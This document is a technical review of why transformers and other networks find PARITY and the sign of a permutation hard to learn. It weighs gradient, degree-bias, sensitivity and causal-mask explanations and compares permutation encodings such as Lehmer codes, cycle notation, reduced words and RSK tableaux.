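Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient, which is how the loss changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) argue that for parities the gradient contains almost no useful information. They assume that all strings are equally likely and that the label is the parity over a subset of positions that the network has to identify.

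For example, three bits have eight subsets, each of which defines a possible target. Suppose the right subset is {1, 2} and the network computes the parity over {1, 3}. The two parities agree when the second and third bits are equal, which happens for four of the eight strings, so the network's accuracy is 50%. Every other wrong subset also gives 50%, so a nearly correct guess does no better than a completely wrong one.

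The same thing happens to the gradient. For simplicity, let the loss be −y·p(x), where y is the correct label and p(x) is the network's output for the string x. Let g(x) be the rate at which p(x) changes with one parameter. The gradient for this parameter is minus the average of y·g(x) over all strings. If y is the parity over a subset S, that average is c_S, the coefficient of that parity when g is written as a weighted sum of subset parities.

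Suppose g is MAJORITY on three bits, which is ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. The gradient then has size ½ if the right subset is a single bit or all three bits. It is zero for all three pairs, so this parameter's gradient does not distinguish between them. Another parameter may have a different g, but the squared coefficients always sum to the average of g², which is 1 here. The squared gradient averaged over the eight targets is therefore 1/8. With 30 bits there are about a billion targets, and if the average of g² is still 1, the average squared gradient falls to about one billionth.

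Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a general version. For N uncorrelated targets, the variance of the gradient across targets is at most G²/N, where G² bounds the mean squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. The derivation doesn't depend on the kind of network, so the bound covers transformers, recurrent networks and MLPs. They also trained an MLP wide enough to express every subset parity. At around 30 bits, it no longer did better than guessing.

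The bound makes failure likely but doesn't prove it. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, point out that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random strings. Proofs that training fails therefore need a further assumption, such as small errors in the gradients.

The argument also has little bearing on full PARITY. If the subset is known to contain every position, N is 1 and the bound allows a large gradient. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable LSTM can solve this case. Their argument is therefore compatible with recurrent networks learning PARITY, but it treats all networks alike, so it can't explain why transformers do worse.

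### How gradient descent finds sparse parities

When a parity depends on only a few bits, the gradient carries a weak but usable signal. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied parities over k of n bits. For 4 of 30 bits there are 27,405 possible subsets, so about 15 random strings contain enough information to identify the right one. But a method that learns only from noisy averages over strings needs on the order of nᵏ strings, which is 810,000 here.

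Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network to learn the parity of k bits in an n-bit string, with n up to 30 and k up to 4. Each kind learned the parity in at least 5 of 25 runs for at least one learning rate, and the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. Transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16 strings.

The network did not seem to be searching at random, even though the error typically stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply. A random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. Runs that began with the same parameters also took similar amounts of time, even when the training strings differed.

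Barak and colleagues attribute the success to a small difference between the gradients for relevant and irrelevant bits. For a neuron that adds five inputs with equal weights and passes on only positive sums, the gradient for the weight of bit i is proportional to the average of y·xᵢ·s(x), where s(x) is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

If the label is x₁x₂, multiplying it by x₁ gives x₂, and the average of x₂·s(x) is 3/16. Multiplying it by x₃ instead gives x₁x₂x₃, and the average of x₁x₂x₃·s(x) is −1/16. The gradient on the weights of the two relevant bits is therefore three times as large as on the others, and has the opposite sign. Training amplifies this difference for many steps before the error visibly falls.

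A sparse parity of k bits has average sensitivity k, and k is also the main factor in its training time, so these results fit both explanations. The difficulty also depends on the network's design. In *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (2025), transformers quickly learned parities of 3 among 40 or 100 bits when they had a built-in output layer that multiplied its inputs. When the output layer also had to be trained, success depended heavily on input length and embedding size.

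### Full PARITY from two kinds of starting weights

A network can learn full PARITY or fail at it depending only on its initial weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, proved this for fully connected networks with two layers. If each weight in the first layer starts as +1 or −1 at random, a network of moderate size learns PARITY perfectly in a moderate number of steps. If the weights start as Gaussian random numbers, accuracy stays at chance unless training takes exponentially long. (The proof of failure assumes slightly noisy gradients and the loss −y·p(x).)

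The ±1 weights work because each neuron's weighted sum determines, from the start, whether the input has an even or odd number of ones, which is the information that PARITY requires. The sum is n − 2m, where m is the number of positions where the input and the weights differ. With the weights (1, −1, 1, 1), for example, a sum of 2 or −2 means that the number of ones is even, and a sum of 4, 0 or −4 means that it is odd. Gaussian weights disrupt this relationship between the sum and the parity of the input.

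Abbe and colleagues predict whether training will fail by comparing the average gradient at the start of training with the gradient for random labels. If the two are almost identical, the network can't start learning. Unlike the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, this test works for a single known function. Neither high sensitivity nor high degree is enough to make a function hard, because the same function can be hard with one choice of initial weights and not with another. The theorems don't cover transformers.

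### A preference for low degree

When many functions fit the training data, a network may learn the one with the lowest degree. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* by leaving a whole group of inputs out of training. They describe a function by its degree profile, which lists the total squared coefficient for each subset size. One profile is lower than another if it has the smaller total at the largest size where they differ. The min-degree interpolator is the function with the lowest profile among those that fit the training data.

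Suppose the target is the two-bit parity x₁x₂, with bits 0 and 1 encoded as +1 and −1, and the string 11 never occurs in training. The function x₁ + x₂ − 1 is correct on the other three strings and has degree 1 instead of 2, but on 11 it returns −3 instead of +1. Abbe and colleagues trained encoders on this target and two others, each with 15-bit inputs. All the learned functions were close to the min-degree interpolator, the lowest-degree function that fits the training data. MLPs had a weaker form of the same bias.

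The two-bit example also distinguishes a bias toward low degree from a bias toward low average sensitivity. Every mixture α·x₁x₂ + (1 − α)(x₁ + x₂ − 1) fits the training data, and its average sensitivity is 2α² + 2(1 − α)². This is 2 at α = 0 and α = 1, and reaches its minimum of 1 at α = ½. A network that only minimised average sensitivity would therefore learn α = ½, but the transformers learned α close to 0.

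An experiment in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* gives evidence against a min-degree bias. Zhou and colleagues trained a decoder on the AND of 20 bits, using only strings of all ones and strings with a single 0 among the first 15 bits. The min-degree interpolator ignores the last five bits because they never change in training, but the transformer was right on every test string, including those with a 0 among the last five bits. The AND of all 20 bits has a higher degree than the AND of the first 15, but its average sensitivity is 24 times lower.

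Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to program length, because one short instruction can search the whole string for a 0. Abbe and colleagues regard it as a boundary case because the input has no irrelevant bits. In their own test with a four-bit parity and one bit held constant, the transformer almost recovered the true function when the input had only those four bits. With a few irrelevant bits added, it quickly moved to the lower-degree function. The two experiments also used different architectures and losses, so they don't show whether degree or sensitivity is the better measure.

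According to *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024), the preference generally weakens when the inputs are not bits. This matters for permutations, whose entries take many values.

Low-degree bias can explain why a network trained on strings with few ones does poorly on strings with many. Abbe and colleagues prove that if the training strings have at most r ones, exactly one function of degree r or less fits them. For the parity of k bits, this function's squared test error exceeds the square of the binomial coefficient C(k − 1, r), which is about a million when k = 15 and r = 10. The bias concerns the choice among functions that fit the training strings, so it doesn't explain why the transformers of Bhattamishra and colleagues couldn't fit theirs for PARITY on 40 bits.

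Abbe and colleagues also used strings with few ones to make PARITY easier. They first trained an MLP on strings with at most one 1, then at most two, and so on. The MLP learned PARITY on 30 bits with this curriculum, but the same network failed without it, even with 100,000 examples.

The gradient argument helps explain why the curriculum improves learning. If each bit is a 1 with probability 0.1, the correlation between two subset parities is 0.8 to the power of the number of positions in which the subsets differ. A nearly correct subset therefore predicts the labels better than a very wrong one. The curriculum doesn't change PARITY's sensitivity, so the improvement came from more informative training data.

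### How many tokens a network must combine

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) introduces another measure, the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a histogram of how often each token occurs in the input, give more than negligible information about the label. Information is negligible if it shrinks faster than any power of 1/n.

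FIRST has a globality degree of 1. MAJORITY and PARITY need no tokens beyond the histogram, because the number of ones determines the answer, though the formal definition starts counting at 1. For a parity over k positions, where k is at most n/2, Abbe and colleagues give the degree as k. The exact number is slightly lower because the histogram gives slight information about the last few bits, but this doesn't affect whether the degree grows with n. For larger k, one can combine the histogram with the n − k irrelevant bits instead, so the degree is about n − k.

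Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance exactly when the globality degree stays bounded as n grows. They proved that training fails on one task with high globality, telling whether a graph is a single cycle or three. In experiments on a similar task, a model with 10 million parameters failed to learn to distinguish one cycle of 2n points from two cycles of n when n was 7 or more, even after 100,000 training steps.

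The conjecture implies that some transformer can learn full PARITY. Abbe and colleagues suggest that it could do this by averaging the bits and memorising the right answer for each average. But the same reasoning applies to MAJORITY, which transformers learn far more easily. Globality therefore doesn't explain the gap between the two functions, but sensitivity does.

### What a causal mask hides

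Decoders have a further difficulty unrelated to sensitivity, because their causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that receives a permutation and a reordered list and has to restore the original order.

If the original list is a, b, c and the reordered list is c, a, b, the first position has to end up with a, which is now second, but the mask keeps the first position from seeing the second. Every permutation except the identity requires at least one position to get an item from a later one, so adding layers doesn't help. Putting the list before the permutation doesn't help either, because the first position of the permutation can then see the whole list but not the rest of the permutation.

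High sensitivity doesn't explain why this task is difficult, because once the permutation is fixed, changing one item in the list changes exactly one item of the output. Alur and colleagues prove that two layers are enough to solve it without the causal mask, or with the mask if blank tokens after the input provide room for the answer. In their experiments, removing the mask raised accuracy from chance to nearly perfect.

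The theorem concerns what a decoder can express, despite the word "learning" in the title. It applies to a simplified model without feed-forward networks, and the restored list must appear at the input positions. It doesn't limit a decoder that gives a single label at the end of the input, such as a parity or the sign of a permutation, because the last position can attend to every token.

### Four functions compared

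The explanations rank the same functions differently. The table uses 40-bit strings. The third column gives the number of possible targets when the type of function is known but not which positions matter.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Possible targets | Degree | Globality | Results with transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 40 | 1 | 40 | 0 | not learned from 30,000 strings |
| Parity of 4 bits | 4 | 91,390 | 4 | about 4 | learned from 30,000 strings |
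| FIRST | 1 | 40 | 1 | 1 | learned, even at 100 bits |
| MAJORITY | about 5 | 1 | 40 | 0 | learned, even at 100 bits |

Only average sensitivity separates PARITY from the other three functions. MAJORITY is in the same class as PARITY by degree, but not by full degree profile, because most of MAJORITY's weight is on small subsets. The sparse parity is the hardest by number of possible targets, and globality gives no reason to expect PARITY to be hard. The causal mask affects none of the four functions.

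In the experiments of Bhattamishra and colleagues, LSTMs learned full PARITY but not the sparse parity, while transformers did the opposite. This result fits the gradient argument better than the sensitivity one, although overfitting may be part of the reason.

The explanations differ most on parities over half of the positions. A parity over 20 of 40 bits should be easier than full PARITY under the sensitivity explanation, but much harder under the gradient argument, because there are about 138 billion possible subsets. Its globality of about 20 also suggests that it should be harder. The MLP results don't show which explanation is right, because MLPs failed at around 30 bits both on random subsets and on full PARITY without a curriculum.

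In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) tested sensitivity more directly with a different task. The model sees a shuffled list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, along with the centre and the end point of one arm, and has to write out that arm from the centre. The only hard step is choosing the first point after the centre, where decoders usually do no better than guessing. Frydenlund had earlier conjectured that the task is hard because the answer depends on a single token, the end point.

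To make the answer depend less on a single token, Frydenlund gave the model several points from the correct arm during training, and decoders then learned the task on small graphs. They did even better in a control experiment with one randomly chosen point from the arm, although the answer still depended on a single token. Frydenlund concludes that the random points helped by creating easier versions of the task, since a point near the centre requires fewer steps. Listing each arm's connections in order also made the task learnable, so the causal mask accounts for part of the difficulty. Frydenlund calls the evidence on sensitivity inconclusive because the extra points may also have added noise.

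Several of these causes may act together. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares MLPs and transformers on noisy sparse parities. The transformers' strong preference for simple functions helped them with noisy data, but when the data also offered a shortcut, they often failed to learn complex functions. A possible reason is that attention finds the relevant positions quickly, but only while the gradient signal is strong enough relative to the noise, which increases as the data become more varied. This is untested because the experiments didn't measure the gradients.

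## Why the sign of a permutation is a hard label, and what each encoding does to it

The sign of a permutation is as extreme among functions of permutations as PARITY is among functions of bit strings. In one-line notation, the smallest possible change, swapping two entries, always flips the sign, and someone who knows all but two of the entries can do no better than guess. Some other ways of writing the same permutation make the sign much easier to read off.

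### The smallest change to a permutation

A single entry of a permutation can't change alone, so the smallest change is a swap of two entries. *Complexity Measures on the Symmetric Group and Beyond* (Dafni, Filmus and colleagues, 2020) uses swaps to extend sensitivity from bit strings to permutations. Every swap flips the sign, and a list of n entries has n(n − 1)/2 possible swaps, which is 10 for n = 5 and 55 for n = 11.

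Dafni and colleagues count the label-flipping swaps in two ways. Their "edge sensitivity" is the number of all swaps that change the label. Their "sensitivity" is the largest number of such swaps that have no entry in common, so it can't exceed n/2. The sign has the highest possible value on both counts, but other functions can be high on one and low on the other. One example is the function on permutations of ten entries that returns 1 if the permutation exchanges at least one of the pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on up to 9 and 10. It returns 0 for the list 1 to 10 in its natural order, and swapping any of the five pairs changes that to 1. These five swaps share no entry, so the function reaches the maximum sensitivity of 5, although the other 40 swaps of this list don't change its label, whereas all 45 change the sign.

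Edge sensitivity is the closer counterpart to sensitivity on bit strings because its average equals the sum of the influences, as average sensitivity does for bits. The sign has an edge sensitivity of n(n − 1)/2 at every permutation.

Dafni and colleagues prove that every function with low sensitivity has a fairly small circuit. The converse is false, because the sign of a permutation is highly sensitive but a short program can compute it by counting inversions.

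### What can be learned from n − 2 entries

Suppose we know only the first three entries of the permutation 31254. The last two must be 4 and 5 in some order, so the permutation is either 31245, which has two inversions and is even, or 31254, which has three and is odd.

The same happens whichever n − 2 entries we know. The two remaining numbers can fill the two remaining places in exactly two ways, which differ by a swap and so have opposite signs. If all permutations are equally likely, both signs are then equally likely, and no rule based on n − 2 entries is right more than half of the time. It doesn't help to choose each place to look at based on what we have already seen, or to ask where a certain number stands instead of which number stands at a certain place. After n − 2 answers, at least two permutations are still possible, and half of those still possible are even.

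Accuracy on the sign jumps from 50% with n − 2 entries to 100% with n − 1, because n − 1 entries determine the last one. For PARITY, the jump comes only at the last bit, since the other bits don't determine it. A model that reads everything in the list correctly except the order of two particular numbers is therefore no better at predicting the sign than a model that reads nothing.

*A recursive construction of t-wise uniform permutations* (Finucane, Peled and Yaari, 2012) calls this kind of balance t-wise uniformity. A set of permutations is t-wise uniform if any t places hold any t different numbers, in any given order, in the same fraction of the set as of all permutations. The even permutations are t-wise uniform for every t up to n − 2, not n − 1 as the paper states. For n = 3 the even permutations are 123, 231 and 312. They are 1-wise uniform because each number stands at each place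 exactly once, but they are not 2-wise uniform because one of them starts with 1, 2 and none starts with 2, 1.

Finucane and colleagues cite a theorem that for n of 25 or more, the only 4-wise uniform groups of permutations are the even permutations and the set of all permutations. A group is a set of permutations that contains the combined effect of any two of its members and the reverse of each. Smaller 4-wise uniform sets exist, but they aren't groups.

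The argument also gives the degree of the sign. Dafni and colleagues define the degree of a function of permutations as the smallest d for which the function is a weighted sum of terms that each depend on d entries. The sign has degree n − 1, the maximum. Any term that depends on n − 2 entries or fewer averages to zero when multiplied by the sign, because for each setting of those entries the sign is +1 as often as −1. A weighted sum of such terms therefore also averages to zero when multiplied by the sign. The sign multiplied by itself averages to 1, so it can't be such a sum.

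This limit applies only to weighted sums. The number of inversions is a weighted sum of terms that each depend on two entries, and the sign depends on whether that number is even or odd. A network can therefore compute the sign from these terms, but only if its last step responds to a difference of one in the total.

### Statistics that give partial credit

Most quantities that mathematicians study in permutations are easier to approximate than the sign. Hamaker and Rhoades (2022), in *Characters of Local and Regular Permutation Statistics*, call a function k-local if its degree is at most k, and observe that the vast majority of the permutation statistics in the literature are k-local for some small k. Kammoun (2020), in *Universality for random permutations and some other groups*, gives two simple examples. The number of fixed points, entries that equal their position in the list, is a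 sum of terms that each depend on one entry. The number of inversions is a sum over pairs of entries. The permutation 31254 has no fixed points and three inversions.

For such statistics, each additional entry improves the prediction. The table shows the share of the variance explained by the best prediction from the first few entries of a random permutation of five entries.

| Entries known | Fixed points | Inversions | Sign |
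|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 48% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 78% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 94% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The column for inversions comes from counting, for each entry, the smaller numbers that follow it. If the list starts with the number v, all v − 1 smaller numbers follow it in some order, so the first entry always contributes v − 1 inversions, which is between 0 and 4. The second entry contributes between 0 and 3, and so on. In a random permutation these contributions are independent, with variances of 2, 1.25, 0.67 and 0.25. The first entry accounts for 2 of the total variance of 4.17, or 48%.

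A model that learns to use one more entry can therefore lower its error on fixed points or inversions immediately, while its error on the sign does not fall until it uses nearly all the entries. An inversion count that is almost right can also give the wrong sign. For example, 31254 has three inversions, so an answer of four is off by only one but makes the permutation even instead of odd.

Knowing that a permutation has many inversions doesn't help predict its sign either. The number of inversions is 2-local, so its average is the same for even and odd permutations when n is at least 4. Hamaker and Rhoades note that multiplying a k-local function by an ℓ-local one gives a (k + ℓ)-local function. The square of the number of inversions is therefore 4-local, so the variance is also the same for both groups when n is at least 6. At n = 11, the averages of all powers of the number of inversions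 up to the fourth are the same for both groups.

A statistic can be non-local and still allow partial credit. Hamaker and Rhoades give the length of the longest increasing subsequence as a famous example of a non-local statistic. In 31254 it is 3, for instance 1, 2, 5. For long random permutations this length is almost always close to 2√n, so a model can get near the right answer from n alone. The sign has only two values, and each is correct for half of the permutations, so a guess from n alone is right only half the time.

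### Permutation matrices and cycles

All of this holds for one-line notation, where each token is one entry. A permutation matrix puts the same information in a square grid, with a 1 in row i and column j if the number j is in position i, and zeros elsewhere. The rows for 31254 are 00100, 10000, 01000, 00001 and 00010.

The determinant of this matrix is the sign of the permutation. Exchanging two rows of a matrix reverses the sign of its determinant, and the identity matrix has determinant 1. For 31254, exchanging rows 1 and 2, then rows 2 and 3, then rows 4 and 5 gives the identity matrix. That takes three exchanges, so the determinant is −1.

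The smallest change from one permutation matrix to another is a swap of two rows, which alters four of the 25 cells and always flips the sign. Each row is only a longer way of writing one entry of the permutation, so the matrix makes the sign neither easier to find nor less sensitive.

Cycle notation describes a permutation by where it sends each number. In 31254 the first entry is 3, so 1 goes to 3. The third entry is 2, so 3 goes to 2. The second entry is 1, so 2 goes back to 1, which closes the cycle (1 3 2). The numbers 4 and 5 go to each other, so the whole permutation is (1 3 2)(4 5).

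A permutation of n numbers is even if n minus its number of cycles is even. Here 5 − 2 = 3, so the sign is −1. The rule works because, as nLab explains, swapping two numbers in the same cycle splits that cycle in two, and swapping two numbers in different cycles merges the cycles, so each swap changes the number of cycles by one. The list 12345 is even and has five cycles of one number each, and every swap from there changes the number of cycles by one and flips the sign.

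The rule works only if fixed points are written as cycles of length one, as they are in *PermuFormer*'s data. When they are left out, as in many textbooks, it is safer to count the cycles of even length. A cycle of k numbers contributes a factor of (−1) to the power k − 1, so only cycles of even length change the sign. The example has one such cycle, (4 5), so the sign is again −1.

In cycle notation, exchanging two numbers never changes the sign, which depends only on where the brackets are. Exchanging 3 and 4 in (1 3 2)(4 5) gives (1 4 2)(3 5), or 41523 in one-line notation, which has five inversions and is still odd. Removing the middle brackets instead gives (1 3 2 4 5), or 34251, which has six inversions and is even.

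We can even write the remaining problem as PARITY. A permutation of n numbers has n − 1 gaps between neighbouring numbers, and each gap either has brackets or doesn't. The number of gaps without brackets equals n minus the number of cycles. For (1 3 2)(4 5) the four gaps contain none, none, brackets and none, which makes three. The sign is therefore the PARITY of n − 1 bits, and opening or closing any one gap flips it. (By convention each cycle starts with its smallest number, so a change to the brackets sometimes requires rewriting the numbers as well.)

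These bits are far from random. A random permutation has 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n cycles on average, which is 2.3 for n = 5 and 3.0 for n = 11, so a model that reads cycle notation has to count only a few brackets. Finding the cycles is harder, since each step depends on the result of the one before, but that work is already done when the permutation is written in cycle notation.

### Inversion vectors and Lehmer codes

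The Lehmer code of a permutation gives, for each place in the list, how many smaller numbers come later. In 31254, the 3 has two smaller numbers after it (1 and 2), the 5 has one (4), and the others have none, so the code is (2, 0, 0, 1, 0). The inversion vector counts the same pairs, but it gives, for each number from 1 to n, how many larger numbers come before it. The numbers 1 and 2 each come after the 3, and 4 comes after the 5, so the inversion vector is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0).

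Each inversion adds 1 to exactly one entry in each code, so the entries of each code add up to the number of inversions, here 3. The sign is −1 if this sum is odd. Severo, Karrer and Nolte (2025), in *Learning Distributions over Permutations and Rankings with Factorized Representations*, point out that the sum is also the minimum number of swaps of neighbours needed to sort the list.

To recover the permutation from a Lehmer code, we take each entry in order, skip that many of the remaining numbers, and take the next one. For (2, 0, 0, 1, 0), we skip 1 and 2 and take 3. Then we take 1 and 2 without skipping anything, skip 4 and take 5, and finally take 4.

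The first entry of the code can be anything from 0 to n − 1, the second anything from 0 to n − 2, and so on down to the last, which is always 0. Any choice within these ranges gives a valid permutation. Severo and colleagues use the code because this lets a model fill in several entries independently and still produce a permutation, which isn't possible in one-line notation. Single entries can also change on their own, so we can count sensitivity position by position, as for bit strings.

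For n = 5, the first entry has three even values (0, 2 and 4) and two odd ones (1 and 3). If it is even, two of its four possible replacements are odd and flip the sign. If it is odd, three of the four are even. In a random permutation the share of replacements that flip the sign is therefore

3/5 · 2/4 + 2/5 · 3/4 = 0.6

The other entries work the same way.

| Entry of the Lehmer code | Possible values | Share of changes that flip the sign |
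|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 to 3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | no change possible |

The code has 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 possible single-entry changes, the same as the number of swaps in one-line notation. All ten swaps flip the sign, but on average only 6.7 of the ten code changes do (six for 31254). For n = 11, 58% of code changes flip the sign on average, and this share approaches one half as n grows, which is the expected value for labels assigned by coin toss.

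This drop helps less than it appears to, because a model still has to determine whether each of the first n − 1 entries is odd or even and then take the PARITY of the n − 1 results. Each of these entries still has replacements that flip the sign, and changing one by 1 always does. The share falls only because an entry with many possible values can also change by an even amount, such as 2 or 4, which does not change the sum's parity.

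However, a model can still predict the sign from the code with better than chance accuracy while ignoring certain entries. If it ignores the third entry, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and assumes that it is even, it gets the sign right two thirds of the time. Doing the same with the first entry gives 60% accuracy. The fourth entry is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so a model that ignores it can only guess, and the same is true of every entry with an even number of possible values. The inversion vector has the same ranges, so these figures apply to it too.

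A small change in one encoding can be a larger change in the other. Replacing the first entry of the code, 2, by 0 gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), which is the permutation 12354. This differs from 31254 in three entries and has the same sign. Swapping the 1 and the 5 in the list 31254 gives 35214, whose code, (2, 3, 1, 0, 0), differs from the original code in three entries.

### Reduced words

A reduced word is a shortest sequence of neighbour swaps that produces the permutation. The letter sᵢ swaps the entries at places i and i + 1. For 31254, *PermuFormer* gives the word s₂s₁s₄. Applied from left to right to 12345, the letters produce 13245, then 31245, then 31254. Each letter changes the number of inversions by one, so a reduced word has as many letters as the permutation has inversions, and the sign is −1 if the number of letters is odd.

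One permutation can have several reduced words. The words s₄s₂s₁ and s₂s₄s₁ also give 31254, because s₄ affects different places from the other two letters and can come at any point. All reduced words of a permutation have the same length, so the choice of word doesn't affect the rule.

Replacing one letter with another never changes the sign. For example, s₂s₃s₄ gives 13452, which has three inversions and is odd like 31254. The new word may no longer be reduced. In s₂s₂s₄, the first two letters cancel and leave s₄, which gives 12354. This has one inversion, so it is still odd. Adding or removing a letter, however, always flips the sign.

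The sign therefore depends only on the length of the word. If we pad the words with blanks to the same length, changing one symbol can flip the label at only two positions. The last letter can become a blank, or the first blank can become a letter. The sensitivity, counted in positions, is thus at most 2 for words of any length.

A transformer with a marker for odd and even positions, like the one in Chiang and Cholak's construction, would only need to look at where the word ends to determine the sign. In *PermuFormer*'s format, a comma separates the letters, so each extra letter moves the end by two positions, and the sign depends on the end position's remainder after division by 4. That is a small complication compared with finding the word, which has 27.5 letters on average for n = 11.

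### The RSK pair

The Robinson–Schensted–Knuth (RSK) algorithm turns a permutation into two tableaux, which are arrangements of the numbers 1 to n in rows, with the numbers increasing along each row and down each column. It inserts the permutation's entries into the first tableau one at a time. If the new number is larger than everything in the first row, it goes at the end. Otherwise it replaces the smallest number in that row that is larger than it, and the replaced number moves to the next row, where the same rule applies. The second tableau records the step at which each place was first filled.

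For 31254, the 3 goes into the first row. The 1 pushes it down into the second row. The 2 and the 5 go at the end of the first row, and then the 4 takes the place of the 5, which moves to the end of the second row. The result is

| | First tableau | Second tableau |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 2 4 | 1 3 4 |
| Row 2 | 3 5 | 2 5 |

Other properties of the permutation are easy to see here. The length of the first row, 3, is the length of the longest increasing subsequence. The sign takes more work. Reifegerste (2003), in *Permutation sign under the Robinson-Schensted-Knuth correspondence*, and Sjöstrand (2004), in *On the sign-imbalance of partition shapes*, independently found the rule

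sign of the permutation = sign of first tableau × sign of second tableau × (−1)ᵉ

The sign of a tableau is the sign of the list we get by reading it row by row, and e is the total length of the even-numbered rows. The first tableau gives 12435, which has one inversion and a sign of −1. The second tableau gives 13425, which has two inversions and a sign of +1. The second row has two numbers, so e = 2 and the last factor is +1. The product is −1, which matches the sign of the permutation.

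Reifegerste's proof starts from permutations that are their own inverses, such as 13254. For these the two tableaux are identical, so their signs cancel, and an older result by Schützenberger gives the sign of the permutation as (−1)ᵉ. Any other permutation with the same first tableau can be reached from one of these by certain swaps of neighbouring entries. Each swap flips the sign of the permutation and exchanges two consecutive numbers in the second tableau, which flips that tableau's sign, so both sides of the formula change together. Sjöstrand instead tracks the signs as the algorithm inserts each number.

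The RSK pair is as sensitive as one-line notation. If exchanging two numbers within one tableau leaves a valid tableau, the exchange flips the sign of that tableau and of the permutation. The permutation 31254 has five such exchanges, three in the first tableau and two in the second. For example, exchanging 2 and 3 in the second tableau makes the two tableaux equal and changes the permutation to 13254, which is 31254 with its first two entries swapped.

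If the list has no decreasing subsequence of three entries, the tableaux have at most two rows and a simpler rule applies. We add up all the numbers in the two second rows, plus the length of one of those rows, and check whether the total is even or odd. For 31254 the total is 3 + 5 + 2 + 5 + 2 = 17, which is odd, so the sign is −1. In general, though, the counting has to be done for both tableaux. Reifegerste also remarks that the number of inversions seems to be harder to recover from the tableaux than the sign. For the other encodings, the sign is usually computed from the number of inversions.

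### Where the work goes

| Encoding | 31254 | How to find the sign | Small change | Does it flip the sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line notation | 31254 | count inversions | swap two entries | always |
| Permutation matrix | five rows with a single 1 each | determinant | exchange two rows | always |
| Cycle notation | (1 3 2)(4 5) | n minus the number of cycles | exchange two numbers | never |
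| | | | merge or split cycles | always |
| Inversion vector | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | add the entries | change one entry | 67% of the time for n = 5 |
| Lehmer code | (2, 0, 0, 1, 0) | add the entries | change one entry | 67% of the time for n = 5 |
| Reduced word | s₂s₁s₄ | count the letters | replace a letter | never |
| | | | add or remove a letter | always |
| RSK pair | 124/35 and 134/25 | formula with two tableau signs | exchange two numbers in one tableau | always |

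The sign of 31254 doesn't depend on how the permutation is written, so the differences between rows come only from the encoding. An encoding can lower the sensitivity because part of the calculation is done before the model sees the input. Writing a Lehmer code for eleven entries takes up to 55 comparisons between pairs of numbers. A model that reads the code has only ten small numbers left to add, and a model that reads the reduced word needs only its length.

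If sensitivity is what makes the sign hard, we would expect reduced words to be the easiest of these inputs, and one-line notation, the matrix and the RSK pair to be among the hardest. Lehmer codes and inversion vectors should be in between. With these, the model still has to compute the PARITY of n − 1 values. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers that learned PARITY on strings of up to 20 bits. A permutation of eleven entries gives only ten values, though the model must first learn which numbers are odd. In one-line notation, it would also have to compare the entries itself, and partial progress on this would not improve its predictions of the sign.

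## Experiments with different encodings of permutations

If low-sensitivity bias makes the sign of a permutation hard to learn, transformers should learn it better from an inversion vector than from one-line notation. *Machine Learning meets Algebraic Combinatorics* (Chau, Jenne et al., 2025) reports that transformers had difficulty learning the sign from one-line notation and did "substantially better" with inversion vectors. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the comparison, so it supports the predicted direction but doesn't show how large the effect is.

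It can't show that sensitivity is the reason, however, because an inversion vector also leaves the model less to compute and allows partial credit.

Only two other experiments with encodings deal with the sign of a permutation. One trains a single model, PermuFormer, on six encodings, and the other gives every permutation its own token. The rest measure other properties, such as the longest increasing subsequence.

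### MLPs and transformers on combinatorial data

The remark about the sign comes from a collection of nine data sets in algebraic combinatorics, the study of discrete objects that arise in abstract algebra. Chau and colleagues trained small MLPs and small encoders on the data sets to gauge how hard they were. They searched for good settings, then trained three networks with the best settings they found.

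| Task | MLP | Transformer | Always guessing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice paths, n = 10 | 90.6% | 65.3% | 66.2% |
| Lattice paths, n = 12 | 98.6% | 86.2% ± 14.2 | 66.5% |
| Schubert structure constants, n = 6 | 99.8% | 91.3% ± 8.0 | 50.1% |
| Quiver classes | 86.5% | 92.9% | 17.7% |
| mHeight, n = 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 94.2% |

A lattice path is a staircase on a grid, and the task is to decide which of two orderings connects a pair of paths. A Schubert structure constant is a whole number associated with three permutations. Quivers are diagrams of arrows, and the model sorts them into seven classes. The mHeight of a permutation is a number computed from certain patterns of four entries.

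Chau and colleagues suggest that low-sensitivity bias hurts transformers on many combinatorial problems, where a small change to the input can change the label completely. They also suggest that the training settings may have been poorly chosen or the transformers too small. The transformers in the table had at most four layers and a width of at most 80. None of these experiments measured sensitivity, and the transformers did better than the MLPs on quivers, so the table is weak evidence about the bias.

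Neither the MLPs nor the transformers learned to convert an RSK pair back into a permutation. For permutations of eight numbers, the MLPs had an error of 0.43 and the transformers 1.51, both worse than the 0.21 from always predicting the average answer.

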